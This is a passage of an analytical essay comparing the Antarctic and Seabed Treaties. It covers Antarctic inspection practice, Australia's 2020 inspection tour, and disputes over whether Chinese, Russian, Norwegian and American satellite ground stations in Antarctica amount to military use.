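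The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity but allows armed forces to support peaceful work. The Seabed Treaty preserves the existing freedom to use the ocean floor, except that it bans one class of weapon there. The table applies both treaties to some ordinary cases. Except for the two vessels, the Antarctic cases are taken to be on land or an ice shelf, and the seabed cases are taken to be beyond the 12-mile zone.

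| Test case | Antarctic Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Naval supply ship | Lawful if it supports research or another peaceful purpose; its government must give advance notice of military personnel and equipment it brings in | Lawful |
| Rifle at a station | Depends on its use: lawful for collecting animal specimens, unlawful for defending the station against a rival | Lawful |
| Listening array | Lawful for recording whales or earthquakes, unlawful for tracking submarines | Lawful for either |
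| Conventional mine | Unlawful | Lawful under this treaty; the laws of war still apply |
| Empty silo for a nuclear missile | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Nuclear-armed submarine passing through | Lawful on the high seas | Lawful in the water above the seabed |

Whether something is allowed in Antarctica depends mostly on its intended use, while on the seabed it depends on what the object is. An inspector in Antarctica can see a rifle but may not be able to tell why it is there. On the seabed, an observer has to recognise only a few kinds of object, and nobody has to prove intent unless a structure might have two uses. In return, the parties accept that the seabed treaty does not restrict conventional weapons or surveillance.

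The Antarctic Treaty's wide ban suited the trouble Antarctica had already had. A ban on nuclear weapons alone would have let Argentina and Britain keep machine guns at their stations after the shooting at Hope Bay.

The Antarctic wording also covers new weapons better. It bans any new weapon brought there for a military purpose, without an amendment or a list of banned weapons. The Seabed Treaty covers a new kind of weapon only if governments agree that it is a weapon of mass destruction, so a powerful new conventional weapon would remain lawful on the ocean floor. But a rule as broad as the Antarctic one requires governments to give up options they cannot yet foresee. They accepted that in Antarctica, while the United States refused it for the seabed.

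The Seabed Treaty exempts each coastal state within 12 miles of its own shore. The Antarctic Treaty has no such exemption for states that claim territory, so Chile may not fortify the sector it regards as its own. Article IV, which freezes territorial claims, makes this easier for claimants to accept. Exempting them would have been unworkable anyway, because three of them have overlapping claims to the Antarctic Peninsula.

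The two bans overlap on the floor of the Southern Ocean. A government might argue that the high-seas clause of the Antarctic Treaty allows it to anchor a nuclear missile in deep water there. The Seabed Treaty would still forbid its own parties to do so, but it does not bind France, which has joined only the Antarctic Treaty.

Neither treaty has a clause about war. The US Marine Corps handbook warns that some nuclear agreements may cease to apply in wartime and gives the 1963 test ban as an example. It does not say whether the Antarctic and seabed bans are among those agreements.

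## How inspection works in Antarctica

The Antarctic ban depends on what people and equipment are for, so a government that doubts another's good faith has to visit its stations and ask. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives Consultative Parties the right to inspect stations at any time. They have done so since the early 1960s, though only a few inspect often and some stations have never been inspected.

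### What Article VII allows

Each Consultative Party may appoint observers, who must be its own nationals. Under the treaty text in Britain's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967* (1967), the party must send their names to the other Consultative Parties and tell them when an appointment ends. It does not have to say where the observers will go or when. South Korea pointed this out in *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections* (2016), a paper for the yearly Consultative Meeting, and added that an appointment can last a very long time.

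An appointed observer has "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica", including every station, installation and piece of equipment. The inspecting state needs no evidence of a breach, and the host may not refuse. States without Consultative status, which have no vote, must also admit observers. Belarus received Australian observers in 2020 and was still seeking Consultative status in 2026.

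Observers may inspect ships and aircraft only at loading and unloading points. Guidance that the Consultative Parties adopted in 1995, reprinted in *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, adds that a ship must fly the flag of a treaty party. In any other case, such as a ship that stays at sea and lands nothing, observers need the master's consent.

Consultative Parties may also observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time.

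Every party must give advance notice, whether or not it has a vote. The duty also covers foreign expeditions organised in the party's territory or leaving from it. If a foreign yacht expedition leaves for Antarctica from a Chilean port, Chile has to report it.

The treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires, but NTI points out that no administrative body oversees how the parties carry it out. Governments check one another's compliance instead.

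### Why Moscow let inspectors in

Tony Press, a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division, and Jeffrey McGee, a professor of Antarctic law, point out in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026) that on-site inspection of national facilities was a sticking point for the Soviet Union throughout this period. They call the Antarctic provision a significant breakthrough but do not explain why Moscow agreed to it.

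The Soviet Union most likely accepted inspection flights and visits in Antarctica because it had little to hide there. Its stations were scientific, and American officials had cited no evidence of military work. At home, secrecy concealed where Soviet weapons were and how few long-range missiles the country had. In 1955, four years before the Antarctic Treaty, Khrushchev had rejected as a form of spying Eisenhower's Open Skies plan, under which each country would have photographed the other's territory from the air.

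Inspection also benefited the Soviet Union. Its observers gained free access to American stations, which the US Navy supplied, and its government gained a permanent vote.

Later Soviet positions fit this explanation. Moscow offered in 1969 to open seabed installations to inspection, at a time when the United States had much more on the ocean floor to protect. The Soviet government kept refusing inspectors at home until the 1980s. Press and McGee credit the Antarctic clause with preparing the way for other treaties, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The connection to the 1987 treaty is probably loose, since it came 28 years later, after a change of Soviet leadership. Maurel argues in *The Antarctic System, a Laboratory for International Inspection Regimes* that the drafters of the Antarctic clause revived an older system of inspection.

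The Soviet Union honored the arrangement by letting American inspectors visit Molodezhnaya, its largest Antarctic station, in 1967 and again in 1983, when relations between the two countries were very bad.

### Notices and checklists

Governments now file their notices in the Electronic Information Exchange System, a database that the treaty secretariat maintains. For example, Japan's report for 2025–26, which MEXT (2026), the country's education and science ministry, included in its committee papers, lists Syowa as a year-round station. It gives the station's coordinates to the second, its founding date of 29 January 1957 and its maximum population of 130, and says that it can handle basic surgery and dental emergencies. The ministry left its advance notice of the 2026–27 season until the autumn, when it would have settled the expedition's plans.

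Inspectors can compare entries like this with what they find on the ground, provided that governments fill them in. At the Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, the parties adopted a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the system, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The wording suggests that some governments file late or leave gaps.

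Observers also carry checklists. The Consultative Parties adopted the first set in 1995 and a revised one in 2010. The 1995 set has separate lists for permanent stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste sites. The station list has 21 headings, and five of its items deal directly with arms and armed forces:

- the number, type and purpose of firearms and ammunition
- the amount, type and use of explosives
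- how the station stores and disposes of explosives
- any military support the station receives
- any military equipment it holds

Waste management alone takes up 15 items. These items reflect the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which governments signed in 1991 as an addition to the treaty and which took effect in 1998. Article 14 gives inspectors a second job, checking that stations protect the environment.

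The lists are optional, and the 1995 guidance tells observers not to use them as a questionnaire. It also asks them to distinguish what they saw from what they took from documents. Some governments complete the list for their own stations before anyone visits. Argentina favours this because it leaves inspectors more time to look around, while Norway warns that the most interesting information is what inspectors find on the spot. Both were replying to a working group on inspection practice that the Consultative Meeting set up in 2016. The Netherlands, South Korea and the United States ran the group, and *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) summarises the replies. The group heard from nine governments and a coalition of environmental organisations, but not from Russia or China.

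### Australia's tour of early 2020

The Australian Antarctic Division, which runs Australia's stations, inspected six stations in January and February 2020 and described the trip in *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020). On 20 December 2019 the treaty secretariat circulated a notice appointing the observers. The four observers were Division director Kim Ellis, a foreign ministry lawyer, a policy adviser and a field leader. They needed an environmental assessment and a permit under Australian law for the trip.

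On 2 January an American flight took the team from New Zealand to McMurdo, the main US station, under the two countries' arrangement to share transport. A smaller American aircraft flew them on to an Italian airstrip, and the Italian programme provided beds and a helicopter.

The observers inspected Jang Bogo on the morning of 5 January. South Korea had opened the station in 2014, and nobody had inspected it before. The station leader, Tae Jin Choi, gave a presentation and then showed them round with his technical staff. They saw the control room, laboratories, clinic and kitchen, then the generators, workshops and warehouses in separate buildings. Outside were the fuel tanks and the tractors that haul supplies inland. They checked the finished buildings against the environmental evaluation that South Korea had published before building the station. At the sewage plant, staff showed them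 a sample of treated water, which was clear and had no smell. That afternoon they went on to a Chinese base about 35 km away.

The rest of the tour went more slowly. The Division's own ski-equipped aircraft joined the team at the Italian station and flew it to two Australian bases, then to the Chinese camp at Taishan, 520 km inland. At Molodezhnaya the Russians gave the observers food, beds and ground transport, and both sides relied on translation software. Bad weather kept the observers there until 3 February and also delayed them at an Australian base. They reached Hobart on 27 February, eight weeks after setting out.

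| Station | Visit in 2020 | Earlier inspections | What the observers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang Bogo, South Korea | 5 January | None | Very well kept; construction close to the published plans |
| Inexpressible Island, China | 5 January | None | New temporary base; rubber fuel hoses and single-walled tanks increase the risk of spills |
| Gondwana, Germany | 7 January | United States 1988–89, Australia 2011 | Clean and tidy outside; nobody there and the buildings locked |
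| Taishan, China | 17 January | None | Impressive solar and wind power; no spill kits in sight near the fuel lines under the snow |
| Molodezhnaya, Russia | 25 January to 2 February | United States 1967 and 1983, Australia from the air 2010 | Large areas of waste, decaying buildings and fuel contamination |
| Mount Vechernyaya, Belarus | 27 January | None | High standard; washing water drains onto bare rock, which the environmental protocol may forbid |

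Each government received a draft of the findings on its station. South Korea sent small corrections, while China, Germany and Russia had no comments. The final report then went to all 54 states that belonged to the treaty at the time, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast*.

### Rockets, rubbish and fuel

The team concluded that all six stations complied with the ban on military activity, based partly on what staff told them. At Jang Bogo, for instance, the report's statement that no military personnel support the station comes from station staff. But the observers also walked through the storerooms and workshops, where it would be hard to hide a large weapon at short notice.

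Molodezhnaya was harder for the Australian inspectors to assess, because it has a disused launch complex for rockets that carried scientific instruments, with an assembly building and a gantry, as well as radar buildings and rows of antennas. Phleger had feared Soviet missile bases in Antarctica in 1959, 60 years before this inspection. The inspectors could not see everything, because some rooms were locked and some buildings were unsafe to enter. They recorded no concern about the rockets, but equipment with a hidden military use is harder to recognise than a gun.

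The team was far more critical of the site's environmental condition. Molodezhnaya covers about 4 km by 3 km and has some 60 buildings, most of them unused, and about 15 fuel tanks that the team estimated at more than a million litres each. One tank had burst in a flash flood and still held oily sludge, and fuel had soaked the ground around it. Seven Russians were working there for the summer. The observers thought they were highly skilled but far too few to clean up the site.

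### Who inspects, and where

In a 2016 paper, South Korea used the treaty meetings' database to count 52 inspections by the end of the 2014–15 season. Twenty-three Consultative Parties had taken part in at least one.

These totals depend on how one groups the trips. Australia's report called its 2020 tour the country's tenth. The Australian Antarctic Division's website lists only one later tour, in 2023, but counts 12 since 1963. The difference may come from 2005, when Australian observers went to the stations on Ross Island in January and joined a British and Peruvian inspection in February. A single inspection may also cover many places. The joint team of February 2005 travelled on a British naval icebreaker and visited 14 stations, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

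A few states inspect much more often than the rest. The working group's table for 1998 to 2015 lists five inspections each for Britain and the United States and four for Australia. Seventeen other states appear in it, and 12 of them, including China, appear only once. The United States has made 16 inspections since 1961, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

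Observers mostly go where travel is easy. South Korea found that they visited the Antarctic Peninsula most often, followed by Dronning Maud Land, a region south of Africa with good air links. King George Island, off the Peninsula, was an extreme example of a convenient destination. Teams kept returning to the same sites and finding little new.

The working group listed 40 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998, and it had no record of any inspection at 34 of them. Most were summer camps, huts or airstrips, and some were no longer in use. Australia preferred to use scarce resources to inspect large stations that could do more damage, and France thought that a lack of earlier visits should not be the only reason to inspect a site.

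Five of the 40 were year-round stations. Four of those had last been inspected in 1982 or the mid-1990s, and the fifth, Russia's Progress station, had never been inspected. Progress is on a stretch of coast called the Larsemann Hills, near Indian and Chinese stations that a joint American and Russian team inspected in 2012. Australians made an official visit to Progress in January 2020 but did not inspect it. In December 2023, Australian observers inspected France's Dumont d'Urville station, which was also among the five.

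### Distance and aerial checks

South Korea estimated that an inspection takes between a week and a few months and usually needs at least three people. France told the working group that many countries cannot pay for the ships and aircraft and that suitable experts struggle to find the time.

Joint inspections spread the cost. Argentina thought they would also extend the system to neglected regions, while Australia warned that they are harder to plan. Germany proposed a limit of three countries per team. Australia also suggested that staff at neighbouring stations could organise joint inspections of their own area to keep travel short.

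Press and McGee recommend more inspection from the air, including with new airborne technology, to reach more places more often. They think this would particularly help states that have few ships and aircraft. The treaty has allowed aerial observation since 1961, so governments would not need to amend it. Australia has already inspected two Russian stations from the air, Molodezhnaya in 2010 and Leningradskaya in 2011. Members of the working group also suggested using satellite images, drones and body cameras, although Australia saw satellites mainly as a planning aid.

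At Molodezhnaya, the 2010 flight detected the environmental problems and the visit ten years later confirmed them, but only the people on the ground could go into the buildings and look at what was inside. Flights are worth using because they can find a new runway or a leaking dump at a station that nobody has visited for decades. They would be much less useful for finding weapons indoors. Press and McGee do not claim that flights can do this well, and they deliberately leave aside the argument about whether inspection can detect military uses of civilian equipment.

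### Surprise and prior notice

Article VII does not require an inspecting state to warn a station, but observers usually do. Press and McGee attribute this to safety, since a team may need a cleared airstrip, a lift or somewhere to sleep if the weather turns. Australia told the working group that calling ahead can also prevent a wasted trip. Germany warned Australia that its Gondwana station would be empty in January 2020, but the observers went anyway and could only look through the windows. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland* reports that Australian observers were also locked out on their previous visit, in 2011.

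The United States is the main exception. The Modern War Institute describes all 16 US inspections as unannounced. In February 2020, a US team arrived by Coast Guard icebreaker at China's Inexpressible Island base, about five weeks after the Australians. The team also went to Jang Bogo and an Italian station, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, the official who led the team calls the visit to the Chinese base a surprise inspection. He adds that American officials had inspected the base years before, though the opening of the permanent station there surprised some commentators.

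The most recent American inspection, in January 2026, took five days and covered Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, describes it as a surprise visit to answer questions about possible threats to US security. A former White House official said Washington suspects China of using its research stations for both military and civilian purposes. China's embassy replied that its activities were consistent with the Antarctic agreements. The parties, including the four states inspected, welcomed the inspection report at Hiroshima in May.

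These accounts come mostly from Americans, who have an interest in showing that their inspections catch people unprepared. The surprise is also limited, because the other Consultative Parties learn the observers' names in advance and so know that someone may come, though not where or when.

Some proposals to improve inspection would make surprise harder. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a call for a regular, planned programme of joint inspections. A published schedule would probably spread visits more evenly and reach more of the neglected stations, but it would also give governments time to move anything they wanted to hide. The United States told the working group that early planning would bring in more countries but limit the secrecy that a surprise visit needs.

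### Reports without penalties

Under the environmental protocol, the inspected state sees the report after a visit and may comment on it. The report then goes to all parties and to an environmental committee. The next Consultative Meeting discusses it in private, and afterwards it is made public. The inspected state is not obliged to change anything in response.

Argentina told the working group that an inspection recommendation is only the opinion of the state that made it. The United States added that station operators, with limited money and other priorities, may reasonably disagree with the inspectors. Norway wanted to separate recommendations from treaty breaches, for which it thought a formal follow-up could be useful. France and Britain suggested that an inspected state could report back after two or three years. The group recommended only that the Consultative Meeting discuss how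 inspected states might respond.

It also recommended discussing the Consultative Meeting's power, under Article 14 of the protocol, to appoint its own observers, who would report on behalf of all the parties. France pointed out that the meeting had never used this power.

A government that finds a serious breach can negotiate with the offending state or propose arbitration. It can take the case to the International Court of Justice only if that state agrees. For lesser breaches, it has to rely on embarrassing the offending state. Australia told the Consultative Meeting in 2011 about waste it had seen from the air at Russia's Molodezhnaya station. When Australian observers walked round the station in 2020, much of the waste was still there, and Russia sent no comment on their report.

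## Stations with military uses in today's Antarctica

An Australian foreign ministry official told an inquiry in 2024 that no government had ever presented a breach of the treaty to a Consultative Meeting, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Upholding principles of Antarctic Treaty System*. Inspectors have mostly complained about waste and fuel. The remaining suspicion is about antennas, telescopes and radars that scientists use and armed forces could also use.

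Weapons cause less worry partly because a base for them in Antarctica would make little sense. A submarine can carry missiles closer to their targets and hide them better. Iran has not built the naval base it announced in 2023.

An antenna is much more useful near a pole. The first weather satellite and the first navigation satellite were both launched in 1960, the year after the treaty was signed, so its drafters had no experience of the satellite equipment that now causes most of the disputes.

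### What a dish near the pole can see

Many satellites that photograph the Earth or measure its weather fly in polar orbits, which pass close to both poles. Some of these orbits are sun-synchronous, meaning that the satellite crosses a given place at the same local time each day, so the shadows in successive pictures match. According to War on the Rocks, such orbits suit uses ranging from weather forecasting to intelligence gathering.

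A satellite 800 km up circles the Earth in about 101 minutes, or about 14 times a day. A dish can exchange signals with it only while it is above the horizon, which at that height means within about 3,000 km. The satellite comes that close to the South Pole on every orbit, so a dish there gets about 14 passes a day. Because the Earth turns underneath, each orbit crosses the equator about 2,800 km west of the previous one, and a dish on the equator gets roughly two northbound and two southbound passes a day. A dish at 70° South, near the latitude of several coastal stations, still gets 12 or 13.

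Each satellite pass lasts at most a quarter of an hour. A motorized dish follows the satellite, which sends down the data it has recorded since its last contact, and the station relays the data home. The longest wait between passes is about ten hours at the equator and under two at the pole. A ten-hour delay is acceptable for studying how a glacier moves, but it may be too long for a weather forecaster or an officer trying to locate a ship.

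The same dish can serve both civilian and military users. Satellite navigation data also help to aim weapons, and weather data support both airlines and military planners. Operators also use ground stations to track satellites, check their condition and send them commands. The US House Select Committee on China's *Pulling Latin America into China's Orbit*, which covers Chinese antennas in Latin America rather than Antarctica, points out that this capability works equally well for military and civilian satellites.

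An inspector can measure a station's satellite dish, watch where it points and ask which satellites it tracks, but cannot learn from this who reads the data after it leaves Antarctica. If the data is encrypted, the inspector could not understand it even on the station's own screens.

### Troll and its customers

Norway's Troll station, at 72° South in Dronning Maud Land, has one of the best-known groups of antennas. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT) runs them as a business. KSAT, owned jointly by the Norwegian state and the defence company Kongsberg, receives data for satellite owners around the world.

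The Norwegian writer Bård Wormdal, who wrote *The Satellite War*, brought Troll into the militarisation debate. By 2014, critics were claiming that Troll and similar facilities breached the Antarctic Treaty (SatNews, 2014). The antennas, their location and their commercial operator are on the public record, but it remains an allegation that their military customers, or civilian customers who pass images on to armed forces, make the station unlawful.

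That allegation is hard to settle when the station is commercial. KSAT may receive an image for a mapping company that later sells it to a defence ministry, and the station's technicians may not know. Norway could fairly be asked to explain a contract made solely to supply an army with pictures of targets, but it is much harder to hold the station responsible for every later sale.

### GLONASS and BeiDou receivers

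Russia and China have their own navigation systems, GLONASS and BeiDou, which work much like the American GPS. Their satellites fly far higher than the ones that photograph the Earth and do not pass over the poles. The operators want sites in Antarctica for a different reason, to spread receivers over as much of the globe as possible.

A reference station is a receiver whose position surveyors have measured exactly. It compares that position with the one the satellites give, and the difference reveals small errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits. A control centre combines readings from many stations and sends out corrections, which improve accuracy for everyone who uses the system, including fishing boats and guided missiles.

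Russia had one GLONASS station in Antarctica, at Bellingshausen on King George Island, and expected to build another, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Delineation of Militarisation in Antarctica*. China opened its first Antarctic reference station for BeiDou on 3 February 2015. According to the same article, a wide spread of such stations should improve BeiDou's accuracy to about one metre, which also helps armed forces track and aim at targets.

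None of this is secret, and no one disputes that GLONASS and BeiDou have military users. The American GPS has them too, and the US armed forces run it. The dispute is over whether improving such a system from Antarctica is itself a military use of Antarctica. On the Russian side, there is little evidence beyond suspicion. The Sea Power Centre's *Russia and China in Antarctica and the Southern Ocean*, published on the Australian navy's website, says that suspicions about Russian and Chinese intentions abound.

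China's receivers may also matter less than they did in 2015. The Lowy Institute's *China's space technology advances, Antarctica's relevance may be frozen out* argues that BeiDou now depends less on Antarctica for accuracy in the southern hemisphere, because China has gained stations in Africa and South America. This weakens the military motive that critics see behind the receivers, but it does not change the receivers' legal position, which does not depend on how much they contribute to missile guidance.

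### Telescopes, a radar and the Zhongshan antennas

Kunlun, a Chinese summer station at Dome A on the high inland ice, has telescopes that benefit from dry air and a night that lasts for months. Astronomers use them to search for exploding stars and planets around other stars. Because the telescopes repeatedly photograph wide areas of sky, they also record passing satellites, which has raised suspicion that the Chinese armed forces use them to follow American satellites. No public evidence shows such use.

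The allegations about Zhongshan, on the coast of East Antarctica, are more specific. AFPC, a conservative American think tank, claims that experts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, helped build a radar there that could interfere with US polar satellites. This may be Zhongshan's research radar, which belongs to an international network for studying the upper atmosphere. If so, the claim needs more evidence, because scientists in many countries run similar radars and share the results.

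China has also planned new antennas at the station. SpaceNews reports that the drawings show four dishes under protective domes, at a cost of 43.95 million yuan (about $6.5 million), and that their stated purpose is to collect data from China's ocean observation satellites. China launched eight of these satellites between 2002 and 2021.

Rick Fisher, an American analyst of the Chinese military, told Fox News that Zhongshan was becoming a place from which China could better target American satellites and guide space weapons. Andrew Jones, a journalist who covers the Chinese space programme, took a calmer view in The China Project's *China builds up its space power in Antarctica*. He thought Zhongshan already had some ability to receive satellite data and pointed out that the United States and KSAT also have ground stations on the continent.

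Fisher's claim goes well beyond the published plan. Dishes that collect ocean data could in principle exchange signals with other satellites, but guiding a weapon against an American satellite would also require the weapon itself and probably sensors to find the target. The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026) notes that American inspectors visited Zhongshan in January 2026. During the visit, they could at least ask what the antennas were receiving.

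### Qinling

The station that has had the most attention recently is Qinling, which China opened on Inexpressible Island on 7 February 2024. It is China's first base beside the Ross Sea, about 200 miles (320 km) from the main American station, McMurdo. A year earlier, CSIS's *Frozen Frontiers* reported plans for a satellite ground station there. It suggested that China could use the site to collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, as well as telemetry (the measurements a rocket sends by radio during flight) from launches in both countries.

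China's foreign ministry rejected the suggestion on the day the station opened. Its spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said that China had built the station in line with international rules and that it would serve science and cooperation. *China opens fifth Antarctic research station, to provide platform for scientific cooperation* (Fan, Xu and Du, 2024), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, described the intelligence concerns as "hyped" by Western media. Any government would issue such a denial, so it is weak evidence either way.

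There is little physical evidence of military use at China's Qinling Station. Radio Canada International's *Satellite imagery reveals construction progress on new Chinese Antarctic base* (2023) reports that American inspectors who visited the building site in 2020 saw no military equipment or personnel. But the station was four years from opening, so the visit could not show how antennas might later be used there. The encyclopedia entry *Qinling Station* cites Reuters as observing that early photographs of the finished base showed no ground station. In *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*, CSIS still expected China to install the antennas in a later phase of construction.

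The curve of the Earth limits what such antennas could pick up. The radio signals that satellites and rockets use travel in straight lines, and Inexpressible Island is more than 3,000 km from the nearest part of New Zealand, so transmitters on the ground in New Zealand and Australia are hidden below the horizon. Defence Connect's *Concerns raised about China’s new research station in Antarctica* mentions rockets from the Arnhem Space Centre in northern Australia, but that site is about 7,000 km away, so a launch there is hidden too.

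A rocket flying south from New Zealand towards a polar orbit would be a better target. At a height of 500 km it would come into view from Qinling about 2,400 km away, so a dish there could record the later part of its flight. The station could also pick up communications satellites above the equator, which sit just above the horizon at that latitude, although a ship closer to either country could probably pick up more. The intelligence claim is therefore partly plausible on physical grounds, but the phrase "signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand" makes the site sound like a much better listening post than it is.

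### McMurdo and military weather satellites

The United States has a better documented case. American antennas at McMurdo have received data from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program, a series of weather satellites that the US armed forces built for their own forecasts, so the satellites are clearly military.

The data also serve civilians. Scientists have long used these satellites to measure the extent of Antarctic sea ice, and forecasters need them to tell pilots whether it is safe to land at McMurdo. An American lawyer could defend receiving the data at McMurdo as support for science and safe flights. But military planners elsewhere receive the same observations, and if China had built the satellites, critics in Washington would surely have listed the McMurdo dish among China's dual-use facilities. This does not mean that China's antennas are harmless, but a rule against every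 antenna with a military user would also ban the American dish.

Australia has considered similar equipment. The Conversation's *Australia wants to install military technology in Antarctica* argued that this is legal because the treaty regulates what people do and hardly mentions technology. On that view, a government may install dual-use equipment as long as the equipment supports science.

### Soldiers, sailors and missing notices

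Armed forces still carry much of the traffic to Antarctica, as they did in the 1950s. Argentina's navy operates the country's icebreaker, its air force flies to Marambio station, and a joint military command organises the logistics. Chile's air force runs a base and an airstrip on King George Island that other countries' programmes also use, and its army and navy have their own stations. The US Air Force flies cargo from New Zealand to McMurdo, and the New York Air National Guard lands ski-equipped transport planes on the inland ice.

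The treaty allows military crews to fly supplies to Antarctic stations, and other governments rarely object, since several of them depend on the same flights. The crews gain experience of polar flying and navigation, as they did on Operation Highjump. Nobody has tried to settle how far a supply flight also counts as training.

Treaty parties have a poor record of giving advance notice of military personnel and equipment. William Muntean, who led the American inspection of 2020, wrote for CSIS that only ten of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, when it began building on Inexpressible Island, and then filed for the next two seasons. But according to the treaty secretariat, almost no party files the compulsory notice of military personnel. If China sent an officer without declaring him, it would therefore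 break the same rule that the United States or Argentina may have broken with many of their own personnel.

Staff at South Korea's Jang Bogo station told Australian observers in January 2020 that no military personnel supported the station. A month later, Muntean's American team found some there, as it did at Italy's Mario Zucchelli station. The personnel at Jang Bogo may have arrived between the two visits, or the staff may have understood "support" narrowly. The American team did not consider the military presence there a breach. A complete notice of military personnel would have cleared up the discrepancy in advance.

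### What makes a measure military

Lawyers could apply the words "measures of a military nature" in at least three ways, based on who runs the equipment, what it is for, or who ends up using the data. The choice of test decides most disputed cases.

| Example | Who runs it | What it is for | Who later uses the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force plane bringing scientists | Unlawful | Lawful | Not relevant |
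| Company dish whose images reach an army | Lawful | Depends on whether the company set out to serve the army | Unlawful |
| Dish for military weather satellites, with civilian staff | Lawful | Disputed: the data help both local flights and military planning | Unlawful |
| Navigation reference station run by a civilian agency | Lawful | Disputed: one correction helps ships and missiles | Unlawful |
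| Published ice measurements that a navy reads | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |

The first test contradicts the treaty, because Article I allows military personnel and equipment to support science. A government could also easily evade it by putting a civilian agency in charge of a military project. Much of the science that the treaty is meant to protect would fail the last test, because parties promise to exchange their results and cannot stop military officers from reading them.

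Judging equipment by its purpose fits the treaty's text best, and the earlier examples of rifles and listening arrays depend on this test. But the test is hard to apply to equipment designed for two purposes. BeiDou's designers meant it to serve both the public and the armed forces, so a receiver has both a civilian and a military purpose.

Muntean reads Article I of the Antarctic Treaty broadly, treating the ban on military measures as only one part of the duty to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes. An activity could therefore be unlawful without resembling a base, a manoeuvre or a weapons test. On this reading, a dish in Antarctica that sent targets to a fleet during a war would breach the treaty even if civilians operated it and no soldier ever went there. The opposite argument is based on space law, where many governments take "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive" and so accept spy satellites.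 The Lowy Institute's *Cold front* discusses the worry that large states might defend military communications or reconnaissance from Antarctica in the same way.

The borrowed argument is weak in Antarctica, where Article I bans even defensive fortifications. A harder question is whether supporting a war elsewhere counts as a military measure in Antarctica, which neither the treaty nor any court or Consultative Meeting has settled. The Conversation's point that the treaty concerns acts helps here, because it means judging each use of a dish rather than the dish itself. A station could be lawful while its dish collects ice images and unlawful the next day while the dish relays targets, though inspectors would find the same equipment in both cases.

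### The case for covert militarisation

Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist in New Zealand, is the best-known advocate of the view that China already uses Antarctica for military purposes. In a 2017 report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, she argued that China had carried out undeclared military activities there. *Is Antarctica demilitarised?*, an earlier warning on the institute's website, The Strategist, explained why a rising power might want Antarctic ground stations. The United States can place antennas on allied territory all over the world. A country without such access has fewer choices, and Antarctica is open to anyone who does research there.

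This argument about motive is the strongest part of the case, and evidence about Chinese institutions supports it. According to CSIS's *Eyes on the Skies*, the PLA is involved in virtually all of China's space activities, and China's civilian space agency is much weaker relative to the military than NASA is. *Frozen Frontiers* reports that the ministry managing China's polar programme also manages its research in the South China Sea, where surveys of the water helped the navy as well. In 2020 the Swedish Space Corporation, which had hosted Chinese antennas in the Arctic, declined to renew its Chinese contracts.

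Official American assessments broadly agree. In a 2022 report quoted by the Soufan Center, the Pentagon judged that China's dual-use technology and research in Antarctica were "likely intended, at least in part", to improve the PLA's capabilities. The Pentagon also said that four Chinese stations could act as BeiDou reference stations. Some of Beijing's own statements have supported these suspicions, according to GeoGarage's *Russia and China repeatedly rejected new marine protection areas in Antarctica* (2024), which names a strategy text from China's National Defense University.

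Other concerns extend beyond antennas. *Polar Apposites*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, lists ocean mapping that could help naval vessels, and measurements of the magnetic field and space weather. Navies and oceanographers both need such data, so almost any polar research programme would look suspicious to anyone who assumed its government had hidden aims.

### Why others find it overstated

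Australia has more reason than most countries to inspect China's stations closely, since three of the five are in the sector Australia claims. Its foreign ministry told the parliamentary inquiry that Australia had regularly inspected Chinese stations and had never found evidence of a breach. Muntean's team also found no weapons, explosives or military equipment at any station it visited in 2020.

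These findings are strong evidence against hidden weapons but much weaker evidence against hidden uses of data. Tony Press told the inquiry that some parties had set up satellite ground stations and used ambiguous research that could have military value. He was describing what the equipment could do and did not identify a breach.

Sceptics also doubt the military benefit. GeoGarage accepts that remoteness and extreme climate limit what the Chinese armed forces could do there with present technology. A ground station in Antarctica has few people to repair it, can be resupplied for only a few months a year and would be very exposed in a war. The Lowy Institute notes of BeiDou that a country has less need of an Antarctic station if it gains friendlier sites elsewhere.

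China may have non-military reasons for its ambitions in Antarctica. Brian Hart of CSIS told VOA (2024) that Beijing regards the continent as one of its "strategic frontiers" and wants a lasting voice in how governments run it. States earn their vote through research, so stations serve that aim without any military use. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish research institute, finds that China's main economic interest is currently in the living resources of the sea. It also argues that Chinese research facilities are important to the rivalry with the United States in space, so it only partly supports a non-military explanation.

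Russia has faced fewer detailed accusations and has said little that would help to judge them. It joined in welcoming the 2026 American inspection report, which covered Russia among others. A government worried about what the inspectors had seen might have responded less warmly, but the report carried no penalty, so Russia risked little by welcoming it.

Public evidence indicates that China has built equipment in Antarctica that its armed forces could use and, in the case of BeiDou, probably do use. Nobody has published proof that China runs its Antarctic stations as a covert military programme, such as a record of a dish serving a military satellite or orders from a PLA unit. Muntean's proposals would make such proof easier to find. He wants the United States to review the data it already has on telescopes and satellite equipment, including equipment for GPS and Europe's Galileo system,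 and to consider adding questions about such equipment to the parties' yearly reports.

### New stations and a longer runway

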